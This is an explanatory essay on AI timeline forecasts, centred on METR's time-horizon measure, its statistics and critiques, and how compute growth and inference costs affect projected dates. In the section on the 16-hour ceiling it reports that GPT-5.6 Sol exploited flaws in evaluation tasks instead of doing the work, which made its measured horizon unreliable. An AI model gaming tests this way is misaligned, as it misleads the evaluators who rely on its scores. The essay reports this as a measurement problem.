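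The methods based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue gave similar dates for an automated coder. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had set the parameters without calculating what they implied, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people guessed the parameters for all three methods and each method relies on the same projected growth in effective compute. An error in that projection would shift all three dates in the same direction.

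Kokotajlo also compared actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario and found that it was running at about 75% of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, so he set his overall median one month earlier than the model's. Lifland again chose a later date than the model's. Brendan Halstead, who published a forecast for the first time, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model and lowered it to 60%.

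Overall, the forecasts moved slightly earlier than in April. They now explicitly assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments or companies deciding to slow it down. Given OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026, that assumption may make a real difference to when the milestones arrive.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have continued to disagree through all of these updates. The AI Futures Project attributes much of the disagreement to intuition. Kokotajlo feels that current progress in coding agents leads to full automation in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland doesn't. Their biggest difference about the period after an automated coder is how quickly they expect AI's research taste to improve.

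*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) appears to be the latest update. When a reader asked in the comments whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced the forecasts, the answer was no, because the model already predicts a series of increasingly powerful systems.

### What the 2026 model knows about compute

None of the changes in 2026 reflects new data on the supply of compute. Halstead noted in August that the model still used its December 2025 projections of compute and staff, although he had since become more optimistic about investment. The projections also didn't fully account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", a backlog of possible gains from larger pretraining runs that could make progress unusually fast in 2026.

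The August version treats training more realistically in one respect. After researchers find a better algorithm, the company must spend time training a model with it before seeing any benefit. Earlier versions applied each software improvement immediately, which made the fastest takeoffs too likely.

The model's website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. The developers explained that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". But inside the model, the index is a rescaled logarithm of effective compute. Each tenfold increase in training compute still adds the same number of points, whether the company spends it on pretraining or RL.

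## How does METR's time horizon give a date, and why did forecasters adopt it?

The AI Futures Model takes its compute requirement from METR's time horizon, but a forecaster can also turn the horizon into a date without estimating compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. This length indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the model runs. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

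### How METR measures a horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from about a second to more than eight hours. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most timings come from contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one contractor needs an hour and another needs four, it counts the task as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

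METR then has each model attempt every task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. In terms of task length, the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

- P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t.
- h is the 50% horizon, since P is one half when t equals h.
- b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8, or h × (1/4)^(1/b). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original tasks. These values imply that b is about 0.58.

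Tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. It always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

### The series and its slope

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the table marks which values came before it.

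| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | before |
| o3 | released April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | before |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | before |
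| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable at this length | after |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which introduced the current suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). A growth rate calculated from the earlier and later values will be slightly too low because the earlier values are too high.

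METR's estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the period:

| Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Since 2019, original paper | 207 days |
| Since 2019, January 2026 | 196 days |
| Since 2023, January 2026 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) |
| Since 2024, January 2026 | 89 days |

All four estimates predate the correction. Later readings, including those that Kokotajlo and Lifland used in April 2026, are closer to four months.

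The choice of tasks also affects the slope. On the original suite, the horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which shortened the doubling time to 131 days. For models released since 2024, the new suite shortened it from 109 days to 89. METR attributes most of these changes to the new mix of tasks and to random noise.

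### Turning the horizon into a date

A forecaster who expects the trend to continue needs only a starting value, a doubling time and a target:

t = d × log₂(H / h)

Here h is today's horizon, H is the horizon at which the forecaster thinks AI will reach the milestone, and d is the doubling time. METR's original paper used a month of full-time work, 167 hours, as an example of a target. From a horizon of 16 hours, that target is 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away.

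| Doubling time | To a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.8 years (early 2027) | 1.7 years (late 2027) |
| 4 months | 1.1 years (spring 2027) | 2.3 years (mid-2028) |
| 207 days | 1.9 years (early 2028) | 4.0 years (early 2030) |

The projections start from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview. The choice of target affects the date about as much as the choice of doubling time. At a four-month doubling time, choosing a target of one working year instead of one working month delays the date by 14 months. Using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest delays the working-month date by 13 months.

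The starting value is uncertain too. The uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling.

METR's measurements can't show how long a horizon would be enough to automate a job, let alone most jobs. Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one because a new model impressed him. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 that the original study gave little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, though it did count against the most aggressive forecasts.

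Forecasters can reply that an error in the target moves the date less when the time horizon grows quickly. If the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold error moves the date by 13 months. In Cotra's biological-anchors model, a tenfold error in the training requirement moved it by nearly two years at the growth rate she and Davidson had expected. The reply depends on the doubling time staying short, because at 207 days per doubling a tenfold error in the target also moves the date by almost two years.

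METR's researchers were cautious about the projection from the start. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) relays an IEEE Spectrum interview in which Megan Kinniment, one of the paper's authors, said that the method doesn't account for real-world complications or changes in the scale of compute. She added that economically valuable work would need more than 50% reliability. In the paper, an exponential trend fitted the data better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Lifland has theoretical reasons to expect faster doublings later, but the 2025 data didn't show any speedup.

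### Why forecasters adopted it

Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model, now works at METR and calls the time horizon "the most useful framework" for making benchmark results intuitive. The AI Futures Project considers benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the human brain for estimating how much compute advanced AI needs. It thinks METR's suite is the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

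One practical reason forecasters adopted the time horizon is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the training compute of their leading models, so anyone forecasting from FLOP has to guess the most important number. METR can measure a horizon with only access to the finished model, though its page lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without one.

The horizon also reflects improvements from any source. If a model completes longer tasks because of RL training, longer reasoning or better tools, its horizon rises, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide whether the gain came from compute or software efficiency. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, but the horizon rose about 60-fold, from 3.5 minutes to 3.6 hours.

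METR's time horizon kept growing during the shift to reasoning models, while training compute stalled in most leading models. The horizon's growth sped up around 2024, but a single exponential trend since 2019 still fitted well enough that METR got the same 196-day doubling time with its old and new tasks.

Older benchmarks were much less suitable for long forecasts because models soon reached the maximum score, and researchers then switched to a harder test whose scores weren't comparable. METR combined three sets of tasks and put them all on one scale, based on how long each task takes a human, so GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could appear on the same chart.

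The result was also easy to explain. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors studied the chart for signs that progress was slowing or speeding up, and that AI companies competed for the longest horizon. This popularity gave forecasters a number that many people already followed, though it is not evidence that the measure predicts automation.

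Forecasters who follow the trend have still made errors. In January 2026, Cotra expected the leading horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours, and she had raised her forecast in case the recent acceleration was real. Claude Opus 4.6 came out weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours. Doubling every four months from that level would give nearly 70 hours by December. In March she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

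### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, stresses that the chart covers only software tasks. He argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most of what people can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new film and discussing its plot sensibly.

METR acknowledges the limits of its tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a similar method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, although the horizons differed greatly and some of the data was less reliable. If the horizon in some field is 100 times shorter than in software but doubles just as fast, every four months, that field lags by 6.6 doublings, or about 2.2 years. Similar growth in other fields would therefore mean that automation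 comes later there than in software, but not decades later.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to differences that METR itself had listed: a program can score every task, no task involves working with other people or agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR's task times also reflect someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, so an employee who knows the code may finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

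METR has since tested models on less tidy tasks. It published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgement, so a long coding horizon may overstate how close AI is to automating research.

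Data from inside the AI companies show a larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's measure with how often AI succeeds at real research tasks. The 80% horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after Naam allowed for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam extrapolated those estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the gap could come from the conversion. The slower pace of METR's newcomers could account for up to a factor of ten of the gap.

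At four months per doubling, a factor of 33 to 41 amounts to a delay of 20 to 21 months. Forecasters could add that delay to their dates if the horizon for real work grew as fast as METR's, but Naam argues that it grows more slowly and that the gap is widening.

### Half the time or four times out of five?

Marcus also considers 50% success a low bar, because unreliability has been the main problem with generative AI. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap equal to 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. Extending its fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 7 seconds, but that figure is unreliable because a small error in the curve would change it enormously. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

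METR's main defence is that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so a stricter standard delays the date by a roughly fixed amount. OpenAI's internal figures cast doubt on this for real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that between March and October 2026 the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

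Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a rough comparison:

| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, slightly slower than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figure is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, though the October value matches Naam's calculation. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would have changed the mix of tasks.

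If the pattern is real, Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth are compatible, because AI's ability to occasionally finish long tasks would be improving faster than its reliability on short ones. A company can use an agent that fails half the time if someone can easily check its work. An agent would have to be much more reliable to replace a programming team, so a date for that based on the 50% horizon may be too early.

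### How good are the human times?

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. METR's January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Witkin objects that the measured times come from a small and biased sample of people.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed more. METR ignores people's failed attempts, and counting them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3.

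At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 in the horizon shifts the date by about five months. A 10% change in the doubling time shifts the date when the horizon reaches a working year by less than three months. These errors therefore matter less than the choice of target. The slope could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, because those tasks would look shorter than they should and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

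A more basic objection is that the chart relies on human time, which may be the wrong measure of difficulty. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make this objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, though they praise the tasks themselves. One task in the suite, writing a payment-processing program, took experts almost 24 hours on average. The program's specification is 3,000 words long and full of special cases, which may be difficult for a model for different reasons than for a person.

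*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, and above 30 minutes difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. But between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rose. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

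This could have made progress look too fast while models were moving through the easy range. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at an hour. METR's January values imply a doubling every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. Two models are too few for a firm estimate, but four months seems a safer doubling time than 89 days for forecasts that start from today's horizons.

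### The 16-hour ceiling

To measure a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of what the model couldn't do. He concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artifact. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

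Cheating by models made the problem worse. In June 2026, METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The values differ because METR varied how it scored attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in a task instead of doing the work. The horizon is shorter if these attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. The lowest and highest values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR didn't consider any of the figures robust.

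The lowest value puts GPT-5.6 Sol behind Claude Mythos Preview, while the highest puts it already past the working-month target. A forecaster can't tell from these figures whether the trend slowed, continued or sped up.

The November suite includes tasks that take people far longer than those in earlier suites, so it should let METR measure longer time horizons. But longer tasks are expensive to time, and METR will often have to estimate how long they take. In its recent assessment of Anthropic, METR measured acceleration with the company's own benchmark index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that this index also covers tasks that are easy to check and could overstate real improvement.

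METR has also proposed a measure that includes cost, which the time horizon leaves out. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested six models on making a small language model train faster, with up to $10,000 for each run. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls the human cost very uncertain, and one task can't establish a trend. But the measure lets forecasters count an agent's compute, including the compute for its experiments, when they compare the agent with a human researcher.

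## Does the time-horizon trend itself depend on growing compute?

METR measured its time-horizon trend during years when developers' compute grew several-fold a year. If that growth helped to lengthen the horizon, the horizon should lengthen more slowly when compute grows more slowly. In that case, a forecaster who extends the trend also needs to forecast compute, even though the extrapolation itself doesn't use an estimate of it.

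### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this directly. Leaving out constants, their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is software efficiency.
- F is the function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.
- E is compute for experiments, and λ sets how much more of it helps.
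- β sets how much harder software gets to improve as it becomes more efficient.

If experiment compute grows at a constant rate, software efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast. If training compute also grows at that rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. This proportionality requires F to be a power law. Whitfill and colleagues infer that F has been a power law, because the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025.

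They also checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The horizon rose roughly with compute to the power 0.454, so multiplying training compute by 4.6 doubles it. The fit was good over about four orders of magnitude, although the line flattened slightly at the top.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

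More distant targets have longer delays because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. Delays also depend on the starting pace. Whitfill and colleagues extended a trend in which the horizon doubles every seven months, but at the recent pace of one doubling about every four months, AI would get much further before 2028. The table starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in March 2026 and assumes that the growth rate of compute halves at the start of 2028. It also assumes that the 80% horizon is 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5.

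| Target | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4 months until 2028 | Delay if it doubles every 7 months until 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | none | 2 months |
| Working month, 80% | 5 months | 2.2 years |
| Working year, 50% | 6 months | 2.2 years |
| Working year, 80% | 1.6 years | 4.3 years |

Compute growth may slow partly because larger investments take longer to carry out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million of computing power almost immediately. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. At around $300 billion, a developer would need a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

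In May 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that AI chips already used about 15% of chip-making capacity, which would leave room for fewer than three doublings before manufacturers had to build new factories. He expected compute growth to slow around 2029 and AI progress to slow two to three years after that.

This lag is much longer than the one in Whitfill and colleagues' model, where software progress adjusts to a new growth rate within months. That is probably too fast, because they ignore the time it takes to train and release an AI model. If the horizon doubles every four months, a lag of two to three years allows six to nine more doublings, or a 64- to 512-fold increase. If Greenblatt is right about both dates, progress would slow in 2031 or 2032, after Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder.

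Leaving human researchers out of the second equation changes the result only slightly. Whitfill and colleagues calculated that halving the growth rate of compute would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% with human researchers included, compared with 50% without them. AI researchers could matter more, because their number can grow much faster. The model excludes a software intelligence explosion by assumption, so its delays apply only if experiment compute limits research.

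### The acceleration of 2024

The model also doesn't easily explain why the horizon began to grow faster. If the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of R&D compute, either compute also began to grow faster or something else changed. Whitfill and colleagues avoid the problem by treating 2019 to 2025 as one steady trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* instead finds a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon in October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2024.

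Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, so that forecasters can compare models from different years. Epoch AI built it because models usually reach the top score on a benchmark within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

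A change in slope is also hard to interpret on a scale like this. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 115 and 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the gap between 85 and 100. Epoch AI's modelling assumptions determine how much one point means. METR's horizon uses a more natural unit, human time, and it also accelerated a few months later, which makes it less likely that the scale alone produced the change in the index's slope.

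In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), Kokotajlo considered two explanations for the faster trend and preferred the one in which developers had begun to scale up RL from a small base. On this view, they couldn't keep scaling it at the same pace once it made up most of their training compute, and growth would then return towards its long-run average. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

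The other explanation was that time horizons inherently accelerate, which Lifland expects on theoretical grounds. The faster growth since 2024 could then be the start of a rise towards infinity within a year or two. Kokotajlo considered this plausible but unlikely, because other benchmarks had also sped up, which the theory doesn't explain.

The disagreement has a large effect on forecasts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the AI Futures Model's parameter for accelerating horizons could move the forecast date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The METR researcher built a model with 8 parameters instead of 33, partly because he didn't think a forecast should depend so heavily on this parameter.

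AI's help with research is a third possible cause, but it doesn't fit the 2024 timing well. According to Lee, o1 could complete tasks that take a person about 40 minutes when OpenAI released it in December 2024. Both accelerations had begun earlier, when the available models were weaker still. AI assistance would better explain any further acceleration in 2026, when models could do much more of the work.

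If RL had caught up with the rest of training by early 2026, the three explanations would imply different results for the year:

| Explanation | Growth of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| RL scaled up from a small base | falls from 15 points a year towards 8 | lengthens towards 7 months |
| Horizons accelerate by their nature | stays near 15 points a year | keeps getting shorter |
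| AI speeds up research | rises above 15 points a year | keeps getting shorter |

### The evidence from 2026

So far the index has neither slowed down nor clearly sped up. Epoch AI reports that its frontier has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models in September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The difference between 14 and 16 is too small to show an acceleration.

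Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several trend shapes, including a straight line and a curve that rises ever faster, to four measures of capability, and tested how well each shape predicted data left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. Progress therefore seems to have moved to a faster but steady pace, apparently because of reasoning models.

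This supports the first half of Kokotajlo's explanation, that RL caused the acceleration, but the slowdown he expected hasn't appeared in the index. RL may not have caught up with pretraining as early as You predicted, though developers don't disclose enough to tell. Larger pretraining runs may also have begun to contribute again just as the gains from RL were fading. If so, the backlog of pretraining gains that Halstead mentioned in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* has only postponed the slowdown.

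Time horizons can't settle the question. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, followed by a big but unreliable jump at the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours. By the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, a seven-month doubling time would have raised that to about 7 hours, and a four-month doubling time to about 8. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but with an interval wide enough to include both predictions and much faster growth. Claude Mythos Preview's result makes a return to a seven-month doubling time look unlikely, but it is at the limit of what METR could measure.

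A forecaster might use the index to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Naam gives a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months, and at 8 points a year, every seven and a half. These are close to METR's recent and long-run doubling times, respectively, so the two measures seem to show much the same change. But the rule can't test whether horizons inherently accelerate, with each doubling taking fewer points than the last, because it assumes that every doubling takes five.

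The best evidence for the third explanation comes from Anthropic, where METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. But Naam thinks much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with its rivals, which would explain why the industry's frontier didn't also speed up.

Unreleased models may also account for part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 times, and METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models. Epoch AI's index can show such gains only after a company releases the models.

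In a passage that thezvi quotes, METR says that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the faster progress of late 2025. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the earlier pace, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look like an acceleration.

According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli made a similar argument about R&D compute. If the economists are right, even an acceleration that looks like AI improving itself depends partly on a growing supply of chips. METR saw no sign that compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this.

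### The price of a longer horizon

Whitfill and colleagues used compute figures that cover training and experiments but not inference. If agents complete longer tasks partly because they use more inference on each one, some of the growth in time horizon depends on an input missing from the forecast.

Toby Ord tried to measure this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He notes that over the seven years of METR's trend, models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Better software and hardware offset some of the added cost, but nobody had published how much. He therefore looked at an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at its 50% horizon divided by the hours the task takes a person. If tasks become three times longer and three times more expensive, the hourly cost stays the same,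 and so does the agent's price relative to a person.

Ord used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that shows how each model's horizon rises with spending per task. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each test, because METR wants to know the best a model can do and so often lets agents run long after they have stopped improving. On the chart, a human engineer costs about $120 an hour, whatever the task's length. AI agents are cheap at first, but after a certain point each additional dollar lengthens the horizon less.

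At its cheapest, o3 cost $40 an hour, while Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents. Agents cost far more near their limits:

- Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its improvement began to level off.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.
- o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times as much as a person.

These prices are per attempt, and the agents fail half the time on tasks of that length. Retrying doesn't always help, because agents fail some tasks near their horizon on every attempt.

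Extending a horizon with inference alone is expensive, judging by GPT-5's two figures. A 45-minute task cost about $10 and a two-hour task $240, so a horizon 2.7 times longer required about 25 times more spending, or roughly ten times more inference for each doubling of the horizon.

On the chart, models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend depends partly on an unsustainable increase in inference. He expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind the trend.

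The data are weak, as he acknowledges. The chart covers only a few models, and METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's price, so their true costs may be several times lower. He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which would have measured the yearly rise directly. A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows a similar link between long horizons and high token use but a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

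Epoch AI objects that every model in the comparison was among the best available when it came out. The comparison can therefore show what the first users of a new capability pay, but not what that capability costs a year later. In Epoch AI's example, an AI first builds a complicated piece of software for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the fastest plausible rate, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If costs fall fivefold to tenfold a year, o3's $350 would drop to the human rate of $120 within six to eight months.

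Ord could be right that the lag is growing, even if each capability eventually becomes cheap. Suppose the hourly cost of each new frontier capability triples every year, while the cost of any existing capability falls fivefold to tenfold a year. A capability that arrives a year later then starts out three times as expensive, and its cost takes another six to eight months to fall to where the earlier one started. The longest horizon that any agent can reach would still double every four months, but the longest that people can afford would double only every six to seven months.

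### Paying once or paying every time

How developers obtained a longer horizon therefore matters for a forecast. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times more training compute, which a developer uses once and spreads over all its users. Doubling GPT-5's horizon through inference took about ten times more compute on every attempt. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models, but over millions of uses the difference in total compute becomes very large.

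The two sources of growth also have different limits. Growth from training slows when developers can no longer expand their runs quickly, whereas growth from inference reaches a limit when an agent costs more than the person it would replace, which can happen while the supply of chips is still growing fast. Suppose the horizon doubles three times a year, and one of those doublings comes from spending ten times more per task. Once customers refuse to pay more per task, the doubling time lengthens from four months to six. Falling prices would still let inference per task grow somewhat, but more slowly than before.

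METR's horizons won't show this limit at first, because METR lets agents spend as much as they can use. A date from its trend is closer to when an AI can first do a job at any price than to when companies would choose it over a person. The earlier date may be the relevant one for an AI company that wants to speed up its own research, because it can afford to pay more than the human rate, at least for a small number of agents.

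More inference also can't replace every improvement in the model. In METR's test of the expenditure horizon, according to The Decoder, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no training speedup that held up under checking. With the same maximum budget, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. On this one task, a better model helped where a large budget had not, so expecting the trend to continue on inference alone is probably too optimistic.
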